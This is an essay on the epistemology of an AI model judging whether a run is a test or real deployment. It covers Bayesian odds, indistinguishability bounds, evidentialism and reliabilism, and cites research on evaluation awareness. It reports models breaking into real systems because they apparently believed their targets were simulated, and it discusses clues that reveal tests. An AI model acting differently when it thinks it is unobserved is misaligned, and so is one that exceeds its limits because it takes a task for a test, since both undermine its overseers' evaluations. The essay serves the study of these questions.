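# Justified belief about being tested or deployed when the inputs look the same

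## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems in evaluations, which are staged runs whose stakes look real but are not. They also release the same systems into deployment, where the outputs affect real people and computers. An evaluation is informative only if a system behaves in it as it would in deployment, so evaluators try to make the two look alike. When they succeed, a system may receive the same input in both. Whether it can then have a justified belief about whether it is being tested or deployed is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds of belief.

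Suppose a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, does maintenance work for a software company. Each run opens with the same request, in the same words, to delete the old customer records on a certain server. In some runs an evaluator wrote the request and the records are invented. In others an employee wrote it and the records belong to real customers. Whether a run is a test or real is called its testing status. The question is whether the model is justified in believing that a given run is a test, or that it is real, and how sure it may be.

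### When two inputs count as the same

Much depends on what "the same input" means, because the phrase covers three different conditions.

Inputs are indistinguishable, in the strict sense, when they are exactly as probable in evaluation as in deployment, so receiving one is not evidence for either setting. Identical wording does not guarantee this. If evaluators send the deletion request every day and employees send the same request once a year, receiving it is evidence of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute applies this point to tests of dangerous behaviour in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in deployment, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. If tasks had the same distribution in both settings, the model would probably suspect a test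 about as often in deployment.

Inputs may also differ in a way that the system cannot detect. For example, employees' messages might contain a non-breaking space where evaluators' messages contain an ordinary one, and the software that prepares text for the model might turn both into the same symbol. An engineer with the raw files could then tell the two kinds of run apart, but the model could not. Whether a difference is detectable depends on the system, and a model may easily detect differences that look negligible to an evaluator. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), even small mismatches between test and production settings can reveal a test.

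Finally, the inputs may differ in a way the system can detect, but the system misreads the difference. For example, a model might see a login record that only a live server would produce and conclude that the evaluators have built a very thorough imitation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described errors of this kind in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises.

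*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that helps to separate these conditions. It counts an agent as evaluation-aware if the agent's behaviour depends on some variable that has positive mutual information with the test setting, meaning that knowing the variable reduces uncertainty about the setting. Any correlated variable qualifies, even a regularity in the structure of prompts. Indistinguishable inputs contain no such variable. If the difference is undetectable, the variable exists but the system's behaviour does not depend on it. A system that misreads a clue does respond to the variable, if only by explaining it wrongly, so it can count as evaluation-aware while it is mistaken about its situation. The definition requires only sensitivity to such a variable, which is less than a belief about being tested. It therefore also includes a system whose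 behaviour shifts because it has overfitted to some quirk of test prompts.

### Bayes's rule and a thousand runs

Suppose that the company runs the model 1,000 times, that every run opens with the deletion request, and that 900 of the runs are tests and 100 are real. The base rate of tests, their share before anyone considers the particular input, is 0.9. Bayes's rule describes how an input x should change the odds:

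P(test | x) / P(real | x) = (P(test) / P(real)) × (P(x | test) / P(x | real))

The left side is the odds of a test after x arrives. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of x in a test divided by its probability in real use. The rule follows from writing P(test | x) as P(x | test) × P(test) / P(x), writing P(real | x) in the same way, and dividing the first by the second, which cancels P(x).

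Every run in the example opens with the request, so the probability of seeing it is 1 in both tests and real runs. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying the prior odds by 1 leaves them at 9 to 1. If the model starts from the base rate, it keeps a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.9 that the run is a test.

Suppose a certain line appears in the server's log in 90 of the 900 tests and in 90 of the 100 real runs. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so seeing the line lowers the odds of a test from 9 to 1 to even. Counting the runs gives the same result, since 90 of the 180 runs with the line are tests. Without the line, the odds rise to 81 to 1, because 810 tests and 10 real runs lack it. A model that cannot read the log stays at 9 to 1 in every run. A model that reads the line but assumes it is part of a test setup may still report 9 to 1, although its evidence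 supports only even odds.

The rule doesn't specify where prior odds come from. The deletion request contains no reference to 900 tests, and it takes a separate argument to settle whether a system may use the base rate as its own prior odds.

### What no guessing rule can do

Suppose next that the model must answer "test" or "real" in every run. Let q(x) be the probability that it answers "test" on receiving x. For a fixed rule q(x) is always 0 or 1, and for a rule that involves chance it may lie between them. The model's rate of correct answers on tests is the sum, over all inputs, of P(x | test) × q(x). On real runs the correct answer is "real", so the rate there is the sum of P(x | real) × (1 − q(x)). If the inputs are indistinguishable, both conditional probabilities equal a single number p(x), and the two rates add up to

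Σ p(x) q(x) + Σ p(x) (1 − q(x)) = Σ p(x) = 1.

The rule q has dropped out, so the result holds for a clever rule as much as for a stupid one. Whatever the model gains on tests it loses on real runs. The base rate does not appear in the proof either, though it matters a great deal to the total number of correct answers:

| Rule | Correct on 900 tests | Correct on 100 real runs | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
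| Always answer "test" | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Answer "test" nine times in ten, at random | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| Toss a fair coin | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Always answer "real" | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The figures for the two random rules are averages. The rule with the best total is wrong in every run where a mistake could hurt anyone. Letting the model abstain does not help, because the two rates then add up to 1 minus the share of runs in which it declines to answer.

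*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) contains a parallel proof for a different task, in which a judge has to tell a clean AI deployment from one that somebody has tampered with. If the two produce identical distributions, no judge can do better than chance, however many samples it collects. The same reasoning covers inputs that are nearly indistinguishable. Let ε be the total variation distance between test inputs and real ones, which is the most that the probability of any set of inputs can differ between the two settings. After N independent observations, the rate of correct answers in testing plus the rate in deployment can be at most 1 + Nε. If ε is 0.01, this limit is 1.01 after one message and 1.2 after twenty. Messages within a run are seldom independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why test and real inputs that are hard to tell apart from one message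 may be easier to tell apart over a long run.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

The claim "this run is a test" is true in 900 of the runs and false in 100, whatever the model believes. The model's credence in the claim is its degree of confidence, such as 0.9. The model believes the claim outright if it treats the matter as settled, for example by planning its next steps on the assumption that the records are invented. It could have a credence of 0.9 without believing the claim outright.

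The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes justification as "the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge". Philosophers disagree about what this standing consists in, but most accept that justification is fallible, meaning that a justified belief can be false. Physicists in the late 1700s had excellent reasons to believe Newton's theory, and their belief was plausibly justified even though Einstein later corrected the theory. Similarly, a model in one of the 100 real runs might be justified in falsely believing that the run is a test.

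On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard kind of counterexample: someone reads three o'clock off a broken clock at exactly three o'clock. The belief is justified, but it is true by luck. A model could be in the same position if somebody forgot to switch off a banner reading "evaluation environment" and it appeared at the top of every run. During a test, the banner would lead the model to believe correctly that it was being tested, but the model would have seen the same banner in a real run.

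A believer can also have good reasons and not use them. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, distinguish propositional justification, which is having justification to believe a claim, from doxastic justification, which is justifiedly believing it. Suppose the model has read a register showing that 900 of 1,000 runs were tests, but concludes "test" only because that conclusion lets it finish the task. It has propositional justification for high confidence, but its belief lacks doxastic justification. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to rest on a reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, sets out several accounts: the reason causes the belief, it seems to the believer to be a good reason, or the believer would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason. The last is the easiest to check for a language model, because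 an experimenter can delete the register from the input and ask again.

A defeater is new information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. For a model that believes it is being tested, a customer's complaint about missing records is evidence that the run is real. If the model learns instead that the register describes last year's runs, it loses its support for "test" but gains no evidence of real use. A defeater may also concern the believer's own reasoning, such as a credible warning that the model says "test" too readily. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) examines an agent that accepts a warning about its reasoning, judges its belief unjustified, and keeps the belief anyway. The paper disputes the natural rule that the belief must always give way to the self-assessment, and holds that such a conflict can even be a sign of competence. It therefore remains open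 how much a model's doubts about itself should count against its conclusion.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that storing information is not enough, since a belief is correct only if it is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and accept that perhaps no model meets them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence indecisive.

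A more modest approach ascribes a belief wherever doing so predicts what the system will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models sixteen differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments. They tested whether a single number between 0 and 1 per case, read as a degree of belief, could account for all sixteen responses. For highly capable models, predictions from that number ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and the models' stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of it. Weaker models did much worse. None of the three domains concerned the model's own situation, so the result makes it reasonable to speak of a model's credence that it is being tested, but doesn't confirm that models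 have one.

Researchers have three kinds of evidence for such a credence. First, they can ask the model, preferably in several ways. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts an answer as a belief only if it stays consistent across related questions. Second, they can observe the model's behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test due to Ward and colleagues, under which an agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as though it observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. A model that behaves equally well in tests and in real use, as its developers hope, therefore gives no behavioural sign of whether it believes it is being tested. Third, researchers can look for a trace of the distinction between testing and real use in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

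Different measures of evaluation awareness can disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models it studied, but the strength of that internal signal hardly correlated with whether a model's output showed any awareness of a test (the coefficient stayed below 0.19). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found only one significant correlation among fifteen. Some of the disagreement may come from the way awareness is measured, since a signal that separates benchmark questions from ordinary chat may reflect their format. The ability to recognise tests also does not imply a propensity to consider whether one is under way and act on the answer, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026)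 treats the two separately.

A model's silence about testing is therefore a poor guide to whether it is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a lack of remarks about testing is no evidence that a model is unaware. That is a little too strong, because by Bayes's rule silence is some evidence if aware models speak up more often than unaware ones, but the weak correlations suggest that the evidence is weak. A model's statements about what it believes need equally careful interpretation. Anthropic first explained its 2026 incidents by the models' belief that their targets were simulated, and later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on the basis of what Claude said it believed.

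### The questions

Suppose the model concludes that it is being tested, both in a test and in a real run that opens with the same request. Is the belief equally justified in both because the evidence was the same, or does it matter how often the model's way of reaching the conclusion yields the truth, or whether the belief amounts to knowledge? How much confidence can a base rate of 0.9 support when the input adds no evidence, and is that ever enough for outright belief? Are real inputs indistinguishable from test inputs, or do they contain clues that models miss or explain away, and how should a model respond to evidence that points in both directions? If the model deletes real records because it took the run for a test, is it fair to blame it for the mistake?

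## Evidentialism: the same evidence justifies the same belief

Suppose the maintenance model receives the deletion request twice, once from an evaluator and once from an employee, and concludes both times that it is being tested. According to evidentialism, a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, so the two beliefs can be equally justified even though only the first is true.

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, apply the principle to belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. A person is justified in taking one of these attitudes to a claim at a given time exactly when it fits the evidence they have then. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green ahead. Our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, so we are justified only in suspending judgement about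 which it is.

The principle concerns the evidence a person has, regardless of how they got it. Feldman and Conee discuss a physicist so absorbed in his success that he fails to hear a colleague's devastating objection to his theory. They argue that if he has no idea anyone objected, his belief in the theory is as justified as before, although the episode reflects badly on his character. By the same reasoning, a model that could have checked whether a server was live but didn't may still be justified in believing that it is being tested, even if it is to blame for not checking.

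The benefits of a belief don't justify it either. Feldman and Conee describe Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is unfaithful but whose marriage will survive only if she doesn't believe it. Not believing it would be prudent, though her evidence supports the belief. Similarly, a model that mistakes a real run for a test could destroy customers' data, so it may have an excellent practical reason to act as though every run were real. On the evidentialist view, this is no reason to believe that every run is real.

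### Mentalism

In a later paper, *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) defend a broader thesis that they call mentalism. On this view, justification depends only on a person's mental states, events and conditions, including dispositional ones. If two possible individuals are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for both to the same extent.

Feldman and Conee argue from pairs of cases. In one, Smith has excellent reasons to believe his colleague Jones owns a Ford, and he infers that someone in the office owns one. Jones is only pretending, but by coincidence another colleague does own a Ford. The pretence prevents Smith from knowing that someone in the office owns a Ford, but it does not weaken his justification for believing it. He loses that justification only later, when he gains good reason to think Jones is pretending. In all the cases they describe, a fact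 about the outside world affects someone's justification only once it has made a difference to that person's mind. They concede that five examples do not prove the pattern has no exceptions.

### The deceived thinker

The best-known argument for this view involves a much more thorough deception. Lehrer and Cohen (1983) introduced it in *Justification, truth, and coherence* as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Suppose that, unknown to us, a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable, but our experiences and reasoning are exactly what they would be if those processes worked properly. Reliabilism seems to imply that our beliefs are then unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen hold instead that we would be just as well justified if the demon existed as if it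 did not. They regard justification as an evaluation of how well someone has pursued the goals of inquiry, and an improbable misfortune does not show that the person pursued them badly. Grundmann's *New Lessons from Old Demons* quotes Cohen (1984), in *Justification and truth*, as finding it "clearly false" to deny that such beliefs could be justified.

Descartes used his demon to ask how anyone can know what the external world is like. The newer argument instead assumes that you are not deceived and compares you with a counterpart who is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives several reasons why many philosophers judge the two of you equally justified. Anyone who calls your counterpart irrational should be able to point to the step where her reasoning goes wrong, but she reasons as carefully as you do and takes the same steps. It also seems harsh to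 accuse her of neglecting a duty when she has considered all the evidence available to her. Wedgwood, in *Internalism Re-explained*, similarly compares two possible worlds in which you have the same experiences and go through the same reasoning. It seems clear to him that the same beliefs are rational in both.

Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, describes a case of partial deception. Claire, a collector, vividly seems to remember that her dealers were honest, and she believes that one of her rings dates from the Viking Age. The dealers are swindlers and the ring is a replica. Her belief seems no less justified than it would be if the dealers were honest and the ring genuine. Egeland argues that mentalism best explains such judgements, because deceived and undeceived believers share their non-factive mental states, meaning states that one can be in whether or not their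 content is true. For example, Claire can seem to remember that her dealers were honest even though they were not, but she cannot know that they were.

Some philosophers reject this verdict and say that the deceived thinker has an excuse for an unjustified belief. Reliabilists have tried to revise their theory to fit the case. Lehrer and Cohen see some reason to say that the demon's victims are less well justified than the victims think. Lehrer and Cohen allow for a second kind of justification, which depends on what would still support a belief if every error were removed from what the person accepts. The victims lack this kind, though they are justified relative to what they actually accept.

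### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a language model with the same weights (the numerical settings that result from training) and the same input carry out the same computation until chance affects their choice of words. Suppose that one copy is in a test, the other is in deployment, and neither has written anything yet. If their mental states depend only on their weights and their input, they are mental duplicates. Mentalism then implies that they are justified in the same attitude to "this run is a test", and to the same degree, although each copy's belief concerns its own run.

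If their shared evidence supports the belief that the run is a test, the deployed copy, like Smith, has a justified but false belief. If the evidence supports the belief that the run is real, the tested copy has the justified but false belief. If the evidence warrants suspending judgement, neither copy is justified in believing either answer, even if it guesses correctly.

The comparison with the demon has limits. The demon's victim is mistaken in taking appearances at face value, whereas a model that deletes real records because it thinks they are invented is mistaken in not doing so. Lehrer and Cohen also find their verdict especially clear when the thinker has good reason to believe that no such deception is going on. The maintenance model has no such reason, because evaluators stage 900 of its 1,000 runs. The two copies are still equally justified, since that depends only on the evidence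 they share, but the demon case doesn't justify either copy in assuming that a request is what it appears to be.

### The case for suspending judgement

One answer to the question of which attitude fits is that neither copy should believe anything about its testing status. Evidence underdetermines the choice between two hypotheses when it supports neither over the other, and the deletion request seems to do exactly this:

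1. The model would receive the request if the run were a test, and would equally receive it if the run were real.
2. The request therefore supports neither hypothesis over the other.
3. A believer is justified in accepting one of two rival hypotheses only if its evidence supports that one over the other.
4. The model should therefore suspend judgement, as we do about the ducks.

If the argument works, it also casts doubt on the model's other beliefs about its task. Grundmann discusses a closure principle on which someone justified in believing a claim must also be justified in believing that every known alternative to it is false. The model knows that being in a test with invented records is an alternative to deleting real customers' records. By this principle, if it isn't justified in ruling out such a test, it isn't justified in believing that it is deleting real customers' records.

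As Grundmann points out, regarding a hypothesis as possible is neither believing it nor having evidence for it, so merely considering the demon does not defeat anyone's ordinary beliefs. Likewise, a model that has good reason to think its run is real should not doubt this just because any run could be a test. Information that tests are common can raise this doubt, because it is evidence.

The argument has a gap between its second and fourth steps, since the request is only part of the model's evidence. Feldman and Conee reply similarly when discussing a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so, and who finds himself believing that the President is in New York. They hold that his belief is poorly grounded, then consider why an ordinary belief based on seeing a book is any better. Part of their answer is that we have collateral evidence, or background information, that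 experiences of seeing a book usually occur when there is a book. These experiences fit with what we perceive through our other senses, and as children we learned from people we had reason to trust that such experiences are of books.

Background information can settle the model's question in the same way. If the model has good evidence of the base rate, the odds of a test stay at 9 to 1 after the request arrives. The odds would be even only if the background information were evenly balanced, or if the model had none and the right response were to treat the two hypotheses as equally likely. A further question is whether odds of 9 to 1 justify outright belief or only a high credence.

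An evaluator may also fake the background information. If evaluators copy a line like "the server is live" from the model's instructions into their tests, the line doesn't help the model tell which setting it is in, because it appears in both. A register of past runs can still help when copied, because it describes the whole collection of runs and may be accurate in both settings. But evaluators can also invent a register, so the model needs some reason to trust it, just as the child needs a reason to trust the adults.

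Another reply is that two hypotheses can account for the same evidence without explaining it equally well. An ordinary physical world seems to be a simpler explanation of our experience than a demon who imitates one. Similarly, an employee who wants old records removed is a simple explanation of the deletion request. The alternative involves an evaluator who invented the records, set up a server and imitated an employee.

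This reply is weaker for tests than for demons. We have no independent evidence that demons exist, but a model may have considerable evidence about evaluators, including that their job involves imitating employees. When most requests of a certain kind come from evaluators, a test is the more elaborate explanation but also the more common one, and simplicity should not outweigh a known frequency. If the inputs are strictly indistinguishable, the two explanations can be compared only on considerations such as simplicity and frequency.

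Appealing to the best explanation is more useful when the inputs differ. Grundmann imagines a voice that claims to be manipulating our experience and then correctly predicts many surprising events in it. The best explanation would be that the voice is telling the truth, so experience alone can give us evidence that we are deceived. Similarly, a model might find that a server supposedly in use for years has no recorded activity before the run began. The missing activity would be strange on a live system but unsurprising in a test.

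The underdetermination argument therefore succeeds only for a model whose background information is missing or evenly balanced. Two models could receive the same request and be justified in different attitudes because they have different background information about how developers use them.

### What evidence a language model has

The evidentialist principle is harder to apply to a language model than to a person, because it is unclear which information counts as the model's evidence. The least disputed part is the context, which contains the instructions, the request, the results of any tools the model has used and whatever the model has written so far.

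Information stored in training may also count as evidence. Feldman and Conee defend two kinds of internalist theory, one that admits only currently conscious states as justifiers and one that also admits what a person retains in memory. On the first, a model that isn't conscious would have no evidence, so applying the theory to models would require some substitute for consciousness. The second is easier to extend to models. Feldman and Conee describe an expert and a novice who get the same view of a woodpecker. Only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like. Similarly, a model trained on many published evaluations may be justified in believing that it is in one, while another model with the same input but without that training is not. To have the same evidence, the two copies must therefore share their background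 information as well as their input.

Stored information can be strong or weak evidence, and it can mislead. In another of Feldman and Conee's examples, scientists have recently removed Hilary's brain from his body and now stimulate it so that his normal life seems to continue. He believes that he ate oatmeal yesterday. In one version he has only a faint, puzzling recollection of eating it, and in the other he seems to vividly remember a typical breakfast. The belief is false in both versions but well justified only in the second. By analogy, a model that faintly associates a prompt with some benchmark has weaker evidence than one that seems to recall the benchmark's name and wording, even if both associations are spurious.

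A model may also have information whose significance it can't work out. Feldman and Conee compare a logic student with a teaching assistant who both know that a certain sentence is true. Only the assistant can see that other sentences follow from it, so only the assistant is justified in believing them. Suppose a model has learned the naming scheme for its developer's test servers but can't connect the scheme with the server name in its input. The scheme and the name together imply that the run is a test, but on this view they don't justify the model in believing that it is.

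The most difficult case is information in the model's activations that the model cannot report. The internal signal that Heidari and colleagues found may be an example. Some internalists hold that only what a thinker can access through reflection contributes to justification, so they would presumably exclude such a signal. Mentalists would include it only if it belongs to the model's mental states. Researchers' ability to extract the information doesn't show that it does, since they can also learn about past rainfall from a tree's rings without the tree having any evidence about rainfall.

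Suppose the signal still causes the model to conclude "test", without giving it anything it could cite or examine. The model would then resemble the clairvoyant, whose belief Feldman and Conee consider poorly grounded however reliable its source. The model's inclination to answer "test" might itself be evidence, but it would not be enough to justify the answer, given how Feldman and Conee respond to a similar proposal from Alvin Plantinga. He suggests that the felt attractiveness of a claim counts as evidence for it. They answer that many beliefs have no such attraction, and that other evidence may outweigh it where it exists.

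However this dispute is resolved, the same attitude is justified for both copies. Identical weights and identical input produce identical activations, so any hidden signal is present in both copies or in neither. If the signal counts as evidence, it may change which attitude fits the evidence, but the change is the same for both copies.

### Whether the copies share all their evidence

The two copies may not have the same evidence if evidence can include facts outside the model. On a factive account, only truths can be evidence, and in Timothy Williamson's influential version, a person's evidence is exactly what the person knows. If the deployed copy knows that an employee sent the request, that fact is part of its evidence. The tested copy may be equally convinced of this, but it cannot know it, because in its case it is false. The copies would therefore have different evidence despite being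 alike internally.

Egeland discusses a version of this challenge due to Clayton Littlejohn. Claire has a counterpart, Blaire, whose dealers really are honest. Blaire knows that they are, so their honesty seems to be part of her evidence, but it seems that it cannot be part of Claire's. Littlejohn observes that the demon case may show only that the two women are justified in the same beliefs, not that they have the same evidence or that their beliefs are justified to the same degree. Egeland defends the stronger claim by allowing false propositions to count as evidence, so that Claire's false belief about her dealers can support her belief about the ring just as Blaire's true one does.

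In *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025), Thomas Kelly agrees with Williamson that our evidence includes publicly known facts, such as the retreat of the glaciers, which a victim of the demon would not have. But if knowledge were the only evidence, the victim would seem to have almost none for her beliefs about the world, and even the most careful victim would be irrational, which Kelly finds unacceptable. He compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler by planting the butler's fingerprints and DNA at the scene. The plan relies on investigators responding rationally to evidence, and would make no difference to investigators who choose suspects out of prejudice. When it succeeds, the investigators have strong evidence for a false conclusion and are rational to believe it. An evaluator who builds a realistic test likewise relies on the model to respond to its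 evidence, because realism would not affect a model that ignored it.

A defender of Williamson's view can reply that deceived thinkers still know how things appear. The victim doesn't know that there is a red wall ahead, but she knows that there appears to be one, and this is some evidence that there is. Kelly considers this the best reply but doubts that it is enough, because people may seldom form beliefs about appearances. He imagines two victims whose beliefs about the world are the same and respond equally well to how things appear, though only one also forms beliefs about the appearances. It seems wrong to count only her as rational. He concludes that experiences themselves can be evidence, just as a headache can justify the belief that one has a headache. If this extends to models, an internal state could be evidence even if the model has no belief about it. But the victim who forms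 no beliefs about appearances could presumably still describe them if asked, so the example doesn't show that a state the model can't report would count as evidence.

Kelly holds that both knowledge and experience can be evidence. You therefore have more evidence than your deceived counterpart, but she has enough for her beliefs to be rational. He answers the objection that your extra evidence is then pointless by saying that it may put you in a position to know things that her weaker evidence would not, even if both bodies of evidence are enough for justified belief. On this view, both copies could be justified in believing that an employee sent the request, but only the deployed copy had the further evidence that comes with knowing it.

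This result depends on two assumptions that may fail for the maintenance model. The first is that the deployed copy knows an employee sent the request. It gains the extra evidence only if it knows this, which is doubtful when nine in ten such requests come from evaluators. The second is that the model has no evidence against its belief, which is part of why Kelly's deceived thinkers are rational. A model that has read the register does have such evidence, so Kelly's account alone does not show that either copy is justified in believing that the request is real.

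## Reliabilism: the same belief judged by how often its source is right

Reliabilists judge a belief by its source, whereas evidentialists judge it by the evidence behind it. When the maintenance model concludes that it is being tested, reliabilists ask how often the model is right when it reaches that conclusion in that way.

### Goldman's account

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the view its best-known form. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which do not justify beliefs, produce a large proportion of errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning, which do, mostly produce true beliefs. Degrees of justification seem to follow the same pattern. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away, and close looks are right more often than distant glimpses.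 Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes or sustains it. The process need not be infallible, but he left vague how reliable it must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that well over half of the beliefs the process produces must be true.

Even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false beliefs. Goldman calls a reasoning process conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. A conclusion reached this way is justified only if the starting beliefs are justified too. If the model infers from a register of past runs that it is being tested, whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the model came to trust the register.

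On this account, a belief can be justified even if the thinker can't defend it. Someone who read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy may still be justified in believing it after forgetting the article, because the belief has a reliable history. Similarly, a model can rarely name the texts from which it learned what test servers look like, but for Goldman this need not make its beliefs about them unjustified.

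The account also applies to internal signals that a model cannot report. If such a signal causes the model to conclude that it is being tested, and the signal is usually right, the belief is justified. Critics object that this reasoning also seems to justify the clairvoyant's belief about the President. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reply by Jack Lyons, who holds that a belief reached without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints. The clairvoyant's power seems to have appeared from nowhere. A signal that developed gradually through training is more like eyesight, though it is unclear what would count as an innate constraint in a neural network.

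Reliabilists have two main reasons for tying justification to truth. Goldman wanted to explain what makes beliefs justified without using notions like evidence or good reasons, which themselves need explaining, and how often a process produces true beliefs can be described without them. The other reason concerns why justification matters. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, quotes Laurence BonJour, a critic of reliabilism, as saying that justification is a means to truth and would be of doubtful worth if it didn't make true beliefs more likely. If being justified consists in coming from a reliable process, the connection between justification and truth is easy to explain.

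### Processes the believer could have used

Goldman noticed that a belief can come from a reliable source and still be unjustified. Suppose Jones's parents lie to him that almost all his memories of being seven are false. He has excellent reason to trust them, but he keeps believing his memories. The memories are genuine and memory is reliable, yet his beliefs seem unjustified because he ignores strong evidence against them. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that, if he had also used it, would have led him not to hold the belief.

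This condition matters when the model has read the server's log. Suppose the model infers "test" from the register and ignores the log line that appears in 90 tests and 90 real runs. If it had weighed that line properly, it would have been undecided, so its belief is unjustified no matter how reliable inferences from the register generally are.

The condition doesn't require the model to investigate further. Goldman says that a belief can be justified even if gathering more evidence would have changed it. The available processes he has in mind are ones such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. So a model doesn't lose its justification just because it could have queried the server and didn't, and Feldman and Conee would agree. It is less clear whether a model keeps its justification if its context contains a log file that has no influence on its reasoning.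 Goldman concedes that "available" is vague.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lyons and Bob Beddor have also objected that Goldman's condition handles some cases badly when one defeater is itself defeated. Suppose the model also has a note explaining that the test software replays lines from live logs. The model would drop its belief that it is being tested if it considered the log line alone, but would rightly keep the belief if it considered the note too. Goldman's condition seems to make the belief unjustified, because one available process would have removed it. Some reliabilists instead treat ignoring evidence as part of the process, so that the model's process is "concluding 'test' while disregarding the log". That raises the question of how to describe a process.

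### Ninety percent of which runs?

Suppose the model always answers "test" when it receives the deletion request. The answer's record depends on which runs we count:

| Runs counted | Number of runs | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Tests | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Real runs | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Runs with the log line | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Runs without the log line | 820 | 810 | about 99% |

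A single conclusion drawn in a real run with the log line belongs to three of these groups. Its source is right 90 percent of the time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

Only kinds of process have success rates, and any piece of thinking belongs to many kinds, so reliabilism has to say which kind counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In an example from Conee and Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. His process could be perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different success rate. Goldman saw that a kind with only one instance would be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. As Sosa points out, such narrow kinds would make every true belief justified. Very broad kinds fail too, since perception produces both justified and unjustified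 beliefs.

Counting tests and real runs separately has the same effect as using these narrow kinds. The belief "this is a test" would be justified in every test and in no real run, which means it would be justified exactly when it is true. A reliabilist also can't require the process to be reliable in both settings. When the inputs are indistinguishable, the rates of correct answers in tests and in real runs add up to 1, so no rule can be right more than half the time in both. A reliabilist who wants to allow justified beliefs about testing status must either pool the runs or give one setting priority.

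Madison divides the problem into the questions of which process to assess, where to assess it, and when. Goldman counts only events inside the thinker as part of the process, so the tested copy and the deployed copy use the same process in different surroundings. The time of assessment also matters, because if the company ran all its tests in spring and all its real jobs in summer, always answering "test" would be right throughout spring and wrong throughout summer.

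The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several proposals for choosing the right kind. James Beebe proposes taking the broadest kind that no further fact divides into groups with different success rates. But if we can divide the runs by the log line, we can also divide them by whether they are tests, which gives one group a success rate of 100 percent and the other zero. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson have objected that Beebe's proposal can make a belief count as reliable just because it is true, as it would here.

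Lyons's proposal works better for the model. He describes a process by its algorithm and any psychological variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way. If the inputs are indistinguishable, testing status doesn't affect the processing, so it can't help define the process. The log line can help define it, but only for a model that reads the line. We can use this proposal to identify the model's process, but we still have to decide whether to assess its reliability over all 1,000 runs or only the 100 real ones.

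Goldman suggests that the relevant processes are content-neutral, meaning that they could operate on beliefs about anything. Otherwise, "believe whatever the Pope asserts" would justify beliefs if the Pope happened to be infallible. With this restriction, a reliabilist can approve of one model's belief and reject another's, even though both models always answer "test" and have the same record. The rejected model answers by reflex. Its process, described without reference to content, is to give a fixed answer whatever the evidence, which would be unreliable on most subjects. The approved model has read the register and infers that a run belongs to the more common type, and that kind of inference can work for many subjects.

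Juan Comesaña replies that the generality problem affects evidentialists too, since they need to explain what it is for a belief to rest on particular evidence. An evidentialist who appeals to base rates must also decide which runs to count. But the evidentialist can limit the choice to frequencies the model has evidence about, while a reliabilist counts the process's actual successes and failures, including those the model knows nothing about.

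### Reliability for degrees of confidence

So far the model has given a yes-or-no answer, but it might instead report a credence of 0.9 that it is being tested. A credence isn't true or false, so reliabilists need another way to evaluate processes that produce credences.

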